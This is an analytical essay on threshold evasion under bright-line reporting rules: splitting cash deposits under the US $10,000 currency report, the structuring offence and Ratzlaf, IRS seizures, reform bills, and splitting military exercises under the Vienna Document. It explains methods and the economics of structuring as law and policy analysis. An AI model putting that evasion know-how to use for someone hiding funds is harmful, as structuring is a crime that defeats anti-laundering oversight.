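# Structuring and threshold evasion under bright-line reporting rules

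## Why fixed reporting thresholds invite avoidance

Many laws require a report only when an event passes a fixed number, such as an amount of cash, a count of injured people, or the size of a military exercise. Threshold evasion means arranging or describing an event so that it stays under that number. Its best-known form is structuring, which means splitting one transaction or event into smaller ones so that none triggers a report. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. A $36,000 cash deposit would trigger a report, but putting the same money into the same account in four $9,000 deposits on different days would not.

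The $10,000 figure is a reporting threshold, the number an event must reach, or under some rules exceed, before it must be reported. In the United States the duty covers sums over $10,000, while AUSTRAC's *Reporting structuring*, guidance from Australia's financial intelligence agency, gives the threshold as A$10,000 or more. A rule with this kind of threshold is a bright-line rule, meaning that its application depends on a fixed, checkable fact. The alternative is a standard, a legal test that takes judgement to apply, such as "significant" or "serious". A bank teller can apply the $10,000 rule by counting. To apply "report unusually large deposits", the teller would first have to decide what is unusual for this customer and this kind of business.

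A reporting threshold needs a unit of account, which is whatever the rule counts as one transaction, exercise or incident. People can stay under the threshold by splitting their activity across units. For American cash reports, the unit is roughly a person's cash dealings in a day. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, explains that banks add together transactions by or for one person on the same day. Four deposits of $9,000 on one day count as $36,000, and the bank files a report. Spread over four days, they count as four separate sums of $9,000, and an earlier FinCEN ruling confirms that banks need not add such deposits together for the cash report.

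### What a fixed number buys

Legislatures sometimes write rules that people can easily get around by timing their transactions. The usual explanation draws on *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, which treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. In Kaplow's account, lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court or an official settles the content of a standard afterwards.

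Under either a rule or a standard, someone has to work out where the line should fall. Lawmakers who write a rule do that work once, in advance, which makes rules more expensive to write. A standard is quick to write, but everyone who has to decide how to act must then do the work themselves, as must every official who judges what they did. Which is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the law. If a rule costs W more to write than a standard and saves s each time someone applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds W ÷ s. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs an extra $2 million to write and saves $10 per use breaks even after 200,000 uses.

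American institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised. At that rate, cash reporting passes the 200,000 mark in less than four days, even without counting the deposits that tellers checked and correctly did not report. The calculation reverses for an event that happens once a decade, because lawmakers could spend years finding the right threshold and almost nobody would ever use it.

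A fixed threshold has other advantages. People know before they act whether a duty applies. An inspector can check compliance by comparing a bank's ledger with its filings, without proving that anyone judged badly. A bank manager cannot spare a friend or pick on a stranger, because the bank must file a report regardless of why the customer is dealing in cash.

A fixed threshold is both overinclusive and underinclusive, because a line at $10,000 catches the honest car dealer and misses the drug dealer who deposits $9,000. This mismatch gets worse as the threshold ages. In a letter summarised by Orrick, lawmakers complained that the cash threshold had not moved in over 50 years, and cited a finding by Congress's audit office that law enforcement accessed only 5.4 percent of the reports. That figure is suggestive at most, since the lawmakers were arguing for a higher threshold and a report that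 nobody has opened yet may still matter later. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, would raise the threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and provide for an update every five years. The Treasury was also considering higher thresholds in September 2026, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported. A higher threshold would spare many honest customers but do little about splitting, since a person with $36,000 could make two deposits of $18,000 instead of four of $9,000.

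Kaplow sees it as an advantage of rules that people can easily find out how a rule applies to what they are planning, which makes them more likely to comply. The same property makes avoidance easy. Under a standard such as "report unusually large deposits", a customer cannot be sure that $9,000 is safe, and has to deposit less or risk being reported. Under the $10,000 rule, the customer knows exactly how much can be deposited without triggering a report.

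Standards can be evaded too. Very often the party that would have to report an event also decides whether the event was "serious", and it can decide in its own favour with little fear of contradiction. Kaplow also warns against confusing the choice between rules and standards with the choice between simple and complex law. Lawmakers can write a complex rule in advance, such as one that adds up deposits over a month or across several accounts. Much of what looks like a weakness of rules is a weakness of very simple rules, which matters for any attempt to fix them.

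### The jump at the line

Fixed reporting thresholds invite avoidance because they create what economists call a notch, a cutoff where a small change causes a jump in cost or obligation. The tax scholar Daniel Shaviro (2010) gives the example of a hypothetical 10 percent income tax that applies only to people earning $100,000 or more, but applies to all of their income. Someone earning $99,999.99 would owe $10,000 if they earned one more cent.

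Real tax codes contain milder versions, and the economist Joel Slemrod collected many of them in *Buenas notches* (2013). In one zone of Jerusalem in 2010, the municipal property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for flats of up to 120 square metres and 54.70 shekels for larger ones. The higher rate applied to the entire floor area, so a flat just over 120 square metres cost its owner about 1,682 shekels a year more than a flat exactly at the limit.

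A reporting threshold works like a tax that applies all at once at a fixed amount, except that crossing it triggers a duty to report. Deposits of $9,999 and $10,001 are nearly identical, but only the second requires a report. A customer with $10,500 can avoid the report by holding back a few hundred dollars, whereas a customer with $500,000 would need to make 56 deposits of $9,000 or less. The incentive to avoid reporting is therefore strongest for events just over the threshold and weakens as they get larger, at least where splitting is the only way to avoid a report.

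Slemrod describes a similar distortion in the US tax on cars with poor fuel economy, which rises in steps. Carmakers had a strong reason to gain a tenth of a mile per gallon if they were just short of a step, but hardly any if they were far from one. He and a co-author estimated that the steps created an average incentive of $4,720 per mile per gallon, against an ideal of $800. He concludes that such steps, or notches, are inferior policy unless they save administrative cost or are more noticeable than smoother schedules. Reporting thresholds can usually be defended on both grounds. It is also hard to see how a duty to file could phase in gradually, as a tax can, though lawmakers could require a short form at one level and a full one higher up.

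### Four ways to stay under

Actors who want to avoid a report have four basic methods, and Slemrod's tax examples illustrate each of them outside the setting of cash.

*Splitting* means dividing one event into several that each fall below the threshold. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people in Jerusalem bought two adjacent flats of under 120 square metres each and knocked down the wall between them, so that they lived in one large home but paid tax as if it were two small ones.

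*Understating* means recording a smaller figure for an event without splitting it up. A US retirement credit that Slemrod discusses can fall by up to $600 when a married couple's income rises from $30,000 to $30,001. Reported incomes cluster around the credit's cutoffs, especially on returns with business income, where the taxpayer has more control over the reported figure. Some of those taxpayers may really have earned less, but the pattern is what one would expect if people adjust the numbers that nobody else can easily check.

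*Reclassifying* moves the event into a category with a lighter duty or none. Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, and manufacturers developed a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, and a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back soon came on the market.

*Delaying* postpones the moment when the event counts. Slemrod mentions salespeople who have already reached their annual target and hold back further sales for the next year. In reporting law, the equivalent is to postpone the discovery or formal finding that starts a deadline. Slemrod also proposes that people respond to taxes most readily by changing the timing of a transaction, less readily by changing how they account for it, and least readily by changing how much they really work or save. He calls much of the evidence broadly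 consistent with that order, but notes that his main example, a rush to sell assets before a known rise in capital gains tax, involves a year-end deadline, when even a few days' delay is unusually costly. If the order carries over to reporting duties, delay and relabelling should be more common than real changes in what organisations do.

### When avoidance pays

A simple model ties these methods together. An actor who cares only about money will avoid a report when

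*cost of reporting > cost of rearranging + (chance of detection × penalty)*

The burden of reporting goes well beyond paperwork, because a report can lead to an inspection, bad publicity, a lawsuit or a tax bill. People who rearrange their activities to stay under the threshold spend time and money and put up with inconvenience.

In an invented example, a firm has an event that falls slightly above a reporting threshold. Reporting it would cost $50,000, while rearranging it to avoid reporting would cost $8,000. With a 5 percent chance of detection and a $400,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $20,000. Avoidance therefore has an expected cost of $28,000, which is $22,000 less than reporting. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection exceeded 10.5 percent.

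Each method bears mainly on a different term. The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Method and changed figure | Saved by avoiding | Cost of avoiding | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $50,000 | $28,000 | gains $22,000 |
| Splitting: rearranging costs $32,000 | $50,000 | $52,000 | loses $2,000 |
| Understating: detection rises to 15% | $50,000 | $68,000 | loses $18,000 |
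| Reclassifying: penalty falls to $100,000 | $50,000 | $13,000 | gains $37,000 |
| Delaying: a later report still costs $25,000 | $25,000 | $28,000 | loses $3,000 |

Splitting raises the cost of rearranging because the firm has to do four times what it could have done once. The risk in understating depends on whether anyone else holds a record. In the table, an insurer is assumed to have its own figure. If nobody else has one and the chance of detection is 1 percent, understating becomes the most profitable method. Reclassifying lets the firm defend its choice of label, and a regulator who finds the label arguable may treat it as a mistake and impose a smaller penalty. Delay saves less because the firm eventually reports, but waiting is often free. Without the $8,000 cost of rearranging, the late report leaves the firm $5,000 ahead.

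The model also explains why some people avoid reports and others don't. A shopkeeper with honest takings has almost nothing to lose from a cash report, so even a small inconvenience should be enough to make splitting transactions not worthwhile. Someone hiding income from the tax office has much more to lose from the same report. The people with the most reason to stay under the threshold are therefore often the ones the rule is meant to detect.

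The inequality shows when avoidance is worthwhile, but it is a poor guide to how many people will do it. Slemrod reviews research on Pakistan's income tax, which had notches so steep that some people just above one would have kept more money by earning less. Many wage earners stayed there anyway. The researchers attributed this to frictions, the practical obstacles to changing one's income, and found that the self-employed responded more. Some people also do not know that a threshold exists, and others would not cheat however much they stood to gain.

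### Adjustment, evasion and coincidence

An event may fall just under a threshold lawfully, unlawfully or by accident, and no one can tell which from the number alone.

Some deliberate avoidance is legal and some is a crime, depending more on the particular law than on the conduct. A carmaker that improves an engine by a tenth of a mile per gallon to escape a tax step is doing what the law rewards, though not quite what its drafters hoped for. Splitting a home into two flats may be merely shrewd, but splitting a cash deposit to evade the report is a federal offence that can bring up to five years in prison, according to FinCEN, even though handling large amounts of cash is legal.

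The difference between a criminal depositor and an innocent one is purpose. The US bank examiners' manual, published by the interagency council FFIEC, describes a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday, and warns against assuming that this is structuring. A shop might take in about that much every two days. In Australia, AUSTRAC tells businesses to report suspected splitting only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that its "sole or dominant purpose" was to avoid the report.

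What looks like avoidance may be an honest reading of a badly drafted rule. Slemrod points out that many American states exempt groceries from sales tax but not restaurant meals, which makes it unclear how to treat a supermarket with a salad bar and a few tables. A grocer who classifies the salad as groceries may be exploiting the distinction or just applying the rule as written.

Purpose is a matter of judgement, so a law that punishes deliberate splitting reintroduces a standard to protect the rule. A standard takes more work to apply, for the reasons Kaplow gave, but it can catch splitting that the threshold alone misses. AUSTRAC describes an offender who made 28 cash deposits of A$9,500, each below the A$10,000 threshold, into a credit card account, often two on the same day. These were part of more than A$2.5 million in structured deposits over five years. The investigation began because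 a bank reported the activity as suspicious.

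## Splitting cash deposits to stay under $10,000

American banks report cash transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN on a currency transaction report. The form covers deposits, withdrawals and exchanges, and records who handled the money, whom that person was acting for and which accounts the money went through. Casinos and money services businesses must file too, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, the GAO. A money services business is typically a shop that cashes cheques, changes currency or wires money abroad. Banks and credit unions filed about 84 percent of the reports in fiscal year 2023, casinos about 10 percent and money services businesses about 4 percent.

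The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 did not specify a reporting threshold, and the Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972. FinCEN officials told GAO that the reason was not recorded, and that the figure may come from a 1945 regulation with the same threshold.

The bank files the report, not the customer, whereas most accident and breach laws require an organisation to report its own failures. The bank has little reason to help a depositor stay under $10,000, and its own records show the deposits.

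### What the same-day rule catches

Since 1987, the Treasury has required banks to add together a person's cash transactions over the business day. GAO notes that this applies only if the bank knows the transactions are by or for the same person. The bank adds up cash coming in separately from cash going out, so a customer who deposits $7,000 and withdraws $7,000 does not trigger a report. Transactions at all domestic branches count toward the totals. Night, weekend and holiday deposits count toward the next business day, so deposits of $4,000 each on Saturday, Sunday and Monday add up to a reportable $12,000.

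"By or for" covers both the person who deposits the money and the person who owns it. If two employees each deposit $6,000 for the same restaurant, the bank reports $12,000 for the restaurant. If one employee deposits $6,000 for the restaurant and $5,000 of her own, she has handled $11,000, and the bank has to report that as well.

The rule depends on what the bank knows, and banks differ in how much they try to find out. Some banks GAO interviewed record who makes every cash transaction, and one large bank does so starting at $500. Three other large banks don't collect this information for transactions below $10,000. A courier who made two $6,000 deposits at one of those three, into two different people's accounts, could easily go unnoticed.

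The table shows what happens when someone splits $18,000 into two deposits of $9,000.

| How the $18,000 is split | Must a bank file a cash report? |
|---|---|
| Two branches of one bank, same day | Yes, if the bank knows that both deposits are by or for one person |
| Two people pay into one person's account, same day | Yes, if the bank knows that both deposits are for that person |
| One bank, Monday and Tuesday | No |
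| Two unrelated banks, same day | No, because neither bank receives more than $10,000 |
| Two people pay into their own accounts, same day | No, unless the bank knows that they are acting for one person |

The Treasury could have caught deposits split between Monday and Tuesday by totaling cash over a longer period, but that would also have triggered reports on ordinary businesses. Under a weekly total, for example, a café that deposits $2,500 a day would be reported every week. Congress instead made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

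### The structuring offence

Until 1986 no federal law mentioned structuring, so prosecutors had to rely on general laws against concealing facts from the government, with mixed results that the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). One appeals court allowed the prosecution of a man who had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some 21 cashier's cheques (drawn on a bank's own funds), each for less than $10,000. Other courts rejected similar cases, some because customers had no legal duty to avoid splitting transactions. The Treasury could have required customers to report as well as banks, but had chosen not to.

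Congress responded with section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code, which took effect in January 1987. It is an anti-avoidance rule, meaning one that disregards or punishes arrangements people make to escape a threshold. The text in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5324* forbids anyone to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements. Attempting to structure or helping someone else do so is also an offence. The ban covers people who spread their cash over several banks, because it applies to transactions "with one or more domestic financial institutions".

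The offence also covers splits over several days, as the case of Casey Lee Paul, a Florida plasterer, shows. Paul had not filed tax returns for years. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) demanded his financial records in 1987, he began turning his assets into cash and gold. He exchanged a $74,500 cashier's cheque for eight smaller ones, six of them for $9,800, and cashed the $9,800 cheques over several days. After a thief stole his van with $85,000 in gold, silver and cash inside, Paul told the police detective that he had been cashing the cheques on different days to stay under the $10,000 limit.

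At his trial Paul argued that structuring had to take place within a single day, since banks only had to add up transactions made on the same day. Eschbach (1994), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the argument because whether a bank had to file a report was "wholly irrelevant" to whether the customer had committed the offence. A customer could therefore go to prison for exploiting the one-day rule even if the bank had applied it correctly.

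### What a defendant had to know

Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a Nevada casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could take a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. Ratzlaf learned that the banks had to report cash too, so he bought a series of $9,500 cheques, each from a different bank, and used them to pay off $76,000 of the debt. At some banks he and his wife asked for two cheques, then cancelled when they were told that this would require a report.

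A jury convicted Ratzlaf after the judge told jurors that the government had to show he knew of the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew splitting was illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty section applied only to people "willfully violating" the law, and the offence already required a purpose of evading the report. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned for the majority that "willfully" would add nothing unless defendants had to know they were breaking the law.

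Ginsburg also argued that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she thinks cash reports make a tax audit more likely. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. The law often tolerates this kind of planning. An 1862 stamp duty charged two cents on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court said in 1873 that a man who paid a $20 debt with two $10 cheques was within his rights. In 1994 a taxpayer could still give someone $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day without having to report a taxable gift.

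Justice Harry Blackmun's dissent relied on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Anyone who splits cash to avoid a report necessarily knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so has little reason to be surprised by a prosecution. Blackmun also rejected the comparison with tax planning. Tax law uses categories and thresholds to influence behaviour, and lawful avoidance is part of how it works. A reporting rule exists only to obtain information, and evading it deprives the government of all of that information.

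This last argument seems the strongest in either opinion, and it applies to reporting thresholds generally. The man with two $10 cheques cost the Treasury two cents, whereas a depositor who avoids a cash report may keep investigators from ever learning that there was anything to look into. The majority's examples have force too, but they mostly show that people with harmless motives can commit the offence, which is a reason to define it carefully or punish it lightly. It is less clear why guilt should depend on a defendant's knowledge of the criminal code.

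Blackmun predicted that the ruling would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases", while the majority replied that juries could infer knowledge from conduct. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors, many pending cases collapsed because agents had never looked for evidence that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Courts also applied the ruling retroactively, and people with old convictions began to petition for release. It is hard to say whether prosecutors could have adapted, because Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring effective September 23, 1994, less than nine months after the decision.

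Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant acted to evade the reporting requirements. In practice, they must show that the defendant knew banks report large cash transactions and split the cash to prevent a report. They do not have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, or that the money came from crime. The maximum sentence rises from five years to ten if the defendant was also breaking another federal law, or if the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

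Ginsburg's shopkeeper would therefore be at risk of prosecution today. The government's lawyer conceded in *Ratzlaf* that the shopkeeper could be prosecuted if knowledge of illegality was not required. Blackmun thought a genuine business reason for frequent deposits would protect her, but wanting to avoid an audit is a weak business reason. Her bank statement would look the same as that of a shopkeeper who takes in $9,500 every few days.

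### Suspicious activity reports

A long run of $9,500 deposits may be much better evidence of a depositor's purpose than a single one. Banks watch for such runs because they must also file suspicious activity reports, which rest on judgement. GAO explains that most financial institutions must file one if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve criminal money, have no apparent lawful purpose, or are meant to evade the reporting rules. The minimum is $2,000 for money services businesses. Congress authorised suspicious activity reporting in 1992, two decades after the Treasury set the cash threshold.

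A suspicious activity report can cover transactions from several days. A compliance officer can look at four $9,000 deposits from different days together, ask why a customer with $36,000 came in four times, and explain in the report what seems wrong. Splitting can therefore give investigators more information than the cash report it avoided, which would have recorded only a large cash transaction, and those are usually lawful.

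The difference in volume adds to this effect. Institutions filed about 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, compared with just over 575,000 suspicious activity reports about structuring to avoid the cash threshold. A depositor who splits $36,000 stays out of the larger set of reports but risks appearing in one about 36 times smaller, where every report concerns someone a bank already suspects. In the decision model from the opening section, this raises the chance of detection. Many of the police agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals who change their behaviour to avoid the $10,000 threshold become more likely to attract a suspicious activity report. From 2019 through 2022, agencies opened structuring reports through FinCEN's online portal more than 450,000 times a year.

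These figures don't measure how many people split deposits undetected. The 575,000 reports record banks' suspicions, so they include innocent customers and leave out anyone the banks failed to notice. Each bank also sees only the deposits made there. If a person deposits $9,000 once at each of three banks, none of them has much reason to be suspicious. Even if all three file reports, somebody has to search FinCEN's database for that customer's name to see the pattern.

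Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers dislike giving their personal details, and cancel or split a large transaction when they learn what information the bank needs. If a customer with lawful money hears about the currency transaction report and then deposits only half the cash, the bank can end up having to file a suspicious activity report instead. The customer may also have committed a federal crime if the aim was to avoid the first report.

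### Seizures of lawful money

For years the most serious consequence for such customers was often losing the money. The 1986 legislation also allowed civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself and can take it without convicting the owner. In a footnote to *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that these forfeitures had never required wilfulness.

Another footnote describes a case in which an eccentric old woman who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house gave somebody cash. The recipient deposited it in several amounts below $10,000, and the government tried to seize the money. An appeals court held that the case should have gone to trial, because a jury might believe the recipient's explanation of wanting to respect the woman's privacy and avoid attracting burglars. The recipient had a lawyer and could afford to appeal, but a small shop that has just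 had its working capital seized may find it harder to contest the seizure.

*Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the IRS had used these powers mainly against money from legal sources. The audit covered more than 300 structuring investigations from 2012 to 2014 and found 21 in which investigators had compromised taxpayers' rights, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Taxpayer Advocate Questions IRS CID's Narrow Reading* (2017).

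The ABA Banking Journal (2017), a banking industry magazine, reported that in 83 percent of the sampled investigations the money came from a legal source and the auditors found no violation of tax law. These 231 cases led to forfeitures of $17.3 million. Another 7.5 percent involved lawful money and a tax violation, and 9.4 percent involved illegal activity or illegal money. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* reported that 210 of the 252 cases with lawful money involved businesses that handle cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations.

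The IRS took $130.6 million in 649 structuring investigations over the whole period. If the sample was typical, around $40 million of that came from lawful cases. Applying the 83 percent to the total would give about $108 million, which is probably far too high because the lawful cases in the sample averaged about $75,000 each, compared with about $201,000 for all 649 investigations.

Some of these businesses may have split their deposits to avoid reports, which is an offence even when the money comes from a legal source. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes the IRS's head of criminal investigation, who said in the agency's defence that the structuring laws do not distinguish between legal and illegal money, that the agency had never violated those laws, and that it had changed its policies over the previous two years.

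The reply is fair on the law, but it does not answer the complaint about how the agency chose its cases. A supermarket with regular deposits of $9,500 is easy to find in bank data and has money in an account that the agency can seize. A drug dealer who uses a dozen couriers and several banks is much harder to find. Techdirt, a critic of the seizures, also wrote that the agency moved quickly and pressed owners to settle, so many never had to explain their deposits to a judge. If so, the requirement to prove purpose gave these owners little protection.

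Congress limited IRS seizures for structuring in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property over a claimed structuring violation only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other criminal violation. It must make a good-faith effort to notify the owners, normally within 30 days. An owner who promptly requests a court hearing is entitled to one, usually within another 30 days, and gets the property back unless the court finds probable cause. The Act applies to the IRS but not to other agencies, and it doesn't change the criminal offence, so a shopkeeper who splits lawful takings to avoid the form can in principle still go to prison.

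### What investigators get from the reports

Annual filings of cash reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, and institutions filed about 167 million in the ten years to 2023. GAO attributes some of the increase to inflation. The threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972, when it was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, so its real value has fallen by 86 percent. Had the Treasury adjusted it for inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports in every year since 2014.

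Investigators look at few of these reports. The 5.4 percent figure that lawmakers cite covers ten years of reports but counts only those opened through FinCEN's portal. Some large agencies also search copies on their internal systems. Counting both sources, GAO found that in 2023 agencies opened less than 3 percent of the reports from the previous ten years. Agencies have had more time to use older reports, but by the end of 2023 they had used the portal to open only 7.6 percent of those from fiscal year 2014.

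These numbers could be too high or too low, because an investigator may download 5,000 reports in a batch and read none of them, or find the answer on the search screen and leave no record of having looked. Nearly all agencies with direct access use the reports, and an estimated 91 percent of them told GAO that the reports were important to investigations or prosecutions. They mostly search by name when they already have a suspect. The IRS, one of the few agencies to keep count, traced about 35 cases a year to cash reports between 2020 and 2022.

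The same survey found that 90 percent of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency. These findings don't account for how cash reports help banks detect suspicious activity, which weakens what looks like a strong argument for dropping most cash reports. People split their deposits to avoid the cash report, and the splitting makes banks suspicious. Without a fixed threshold, a launderer could deposit $200,000 at once with a plausible story about selling a boat, and the bank would have only the story to judge. Counting how often investigators open cash reports would not capture this benefit. The benefit also does not show that $10,000 is the right figure, since a higher threshold that launderers knew about would have a similar effect on larger sums.

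FinCEN's estimates imply that each report costs about $3.40 to file, while several banks and credit unions gave GAO figures between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports a year, the total would be about $71 million at FinCEN's figure and $209 million at $10, the low end of the institutions' range.

### Raising the threshold

By late 2026, a higher threshold had support in both parties but had not been adopted. H.R. 1799, a bill to raise the threshold to $30,000, came out of committee in the U.S. House of Representatives in March 2026. It would also double the usual minimum for suspicious activity reports to $10,000 and raise the minimum for money services businesses from $2,000 to $3,000. In July, Roland (2026) reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* that FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had told lawmakers that Treasury leaders were discussing the thresholds, although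 the agency's current rule proposal did not change them. PYMNTS reported that in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested linking higher thresholds to how long a bank has known a customer.

Most police agencies would rather keep the current $10,000 threshold. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76 percent thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime, and about half thought a lower one would help. Agencies do not bear the cost of filing, so their preference for more reports is not surprising. Homeland Security investigators objected more specifically that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it.

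A higher threshold would end some avoidance. A customer who now splits a $25,000 deposit to escape the paperwork would have no reason to do so if the threshold were $30,000. Even a $20,000 threshold would have eliminated 65 percent of the cash reports in fiscal year 2023. GAO expects there might be fewer structuring reports as well.

The bill would make splitting easier for someone with a lot of cash to hide. Banking $500,000 in deposits of $9,000 or less now takes 56 deposits, while under the bill it would take 19 deposits of up to $27,000. Banks would still have to report those deposits if they looked suspicious, because together they far exceed the new $10,000 minimum for such reports. But bank staff would have to learn to notice deposits of $27,000 instead of $9,000, and a business with large takings can explain a few big deposits more easily than dozens of small ones. Bessent's idea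 might create another way to evade reporting, since it would give launderers a reason to recruit people with old accounts.

### Lowering it at the border

FinCEN has also lowered the reporting threshold along the Mexican border, using a power to impose temporary rules on chosen areas. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, as part of a campaign against drug cartels. About 1.3 million people lived in those ZIP codes, according to American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border*. Six months later FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, and extended the order from ZIP codes to whole counties, according to the trade article *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. The September 2026 version covers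 cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000 at certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026).

Judges in California and Texas blocked enforcement of the orders while businesses' lawsuits went ahead, and two appeals courts upheld those decisions in 2026. In the second ruling, on December 7, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that FinCEN seemed to have picked $200 with no basis at all. Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026) takes its title from her opinion. An internal memo that the government cited in its defence listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such businesses, neither of them on the border. The panel also found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by skipping public comment. FinCEN officials could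 not explain to GAO why the original threshold was set at $10,000 either, though that figure has been in use for half a century.

A $200 threshold does little to stop splitting. It applies to many more transactions, but it also creates a new cutoff that customers can stay under. Suspicious activity reports, which rely on judgement, are a weak backstop at this level because money services businesses only have to file them from $2,000 upwards. American Banker noted that FinCEN could ask, but not require, these businesses to report smaller transactions that seemed designed to evade the $200 threshold. A customer who sent $900 as five transfers of $180 on different days would not trigger a mandatory report of either kind.

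Customers could also go elsewhere. In the California case, the appeals court accepted that people would probably take their business to counties outside the order rather than give the information it required, according to *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026), an account by The Identity Project, a civil liberties group. This is a prediction, not a measurement of where customers went, and it comes from a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs had an incentive to stress lost customers. Changes in the national threshold can't be used to measure the effect either, because it has stayed the same since 1972.

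The prediction is still plausible, because crossing a county line takes much less effort than splitting. Under the original order, someone who wanted to send $9,000 unreported could make 50 transfers of $180, spread over different days or shops. Or they could drive to a shop outside the covered ZIP codes and send the whole $9,000 at once, with no cash report.

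## Splitting military exercises to avoid observers

Governments also face reporting thresholds, and some appear to split military exercises to stay below them, much as depositors split cash. The main rules are in the Vienna Document, an agreement among the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). A government planning a large land exercise must tell the other members in advance, and if the exercise is larger still, it must let them send observers. These rules make it harder to mistake an exercise for an attack, or to pass off an attack as an exercise.

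The members adopted the first version of the Vienna Document in 1990 and last reissued the document in 2011. It covers all of Europe, including Russia as far east as the Urals, and Central Asia. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), a report for a Russian think tank, describes it as "politically binding", which means that governments have promised to follow it but no court can make them.

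### Notice at 9,000 troops, observers at 13,000

*The Vienna Document* (Arms Control Association, 2023) lists the thresholds below. Reaching any one of them triggers the duty.

| Forces in the exercise | Notice at least 42 days ahead | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more | 250 | 250 |

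For parachute assaults and landings by sea or helicopter, governments must invite observers from 3,500 troops.

Commentators sometimes confuse the thresholds for advance notice and observers. Litzenberger's *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017) puts the threshold for notice at 13,000 troops, even though he had just served as the US deputy representative to NATO. The mistake may come from the agreement's 1986 predecessor, which required notice at 13,000. Today, an exercise with 12,700 troops requires 42 days' notice but not observers.

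Hosting observers is a much greater burden than giving notice of an exercise. According to Litzenberger, for as long as the exercise stays above the threshold, the host must brief observers on the scenario, let them talk to individual soldiers and fly them over the exercise. A government with something to hide, or with new equipment that might break down in public, therefore has more reason to avoid the 13,000-troop threshold for observers than the 9,000-troop threshold for notice.

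### One command, one exercise

The rules define an exercise by its "single operational command", so troops under different commands belong to different exercises, even if they train in the same week. The European Leadership Network's *Not so quiet on the Western Front* (2025) identifies this as a loophole that lets governments organise exercises to avoid scrutiny.

Suppose an army sends 36,000 troops on exercise at once. If they are all under one command, the government must give notice and invite observers. If it divides them among three commands of 12,000, it must give three notices but doesn't have to invite observers. If it divides them among five commands of 7,200, it doesn't have to tell anyone.

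Some rule of this kind is necessary because a large army always has units training somewhere. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets With Zapad-2017*, warns that counting all simultaneous Russian activity as one exercise would require doing the same for NATO, and would wrongly combine many small, unrelated exercises into one huge one. The rule's weakness is that generals can change command arrangements without moving troops, and outsiders can't see those arrangements in satellite images.

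Armies can also split an exercise over time, because the thresholds apply to the number of troops taking part at any one moment. After the 2016 Kavkaz exercise in southern Russia, the news agency TASS reported that more than 120,000 soldiers and civilians had participated, but never more than 12,500 at once in the southern area. If that was accurate, Russia could stay under the threshold by having troops take turns, much as a bank customer can by spreading a large cash deposit over several days.

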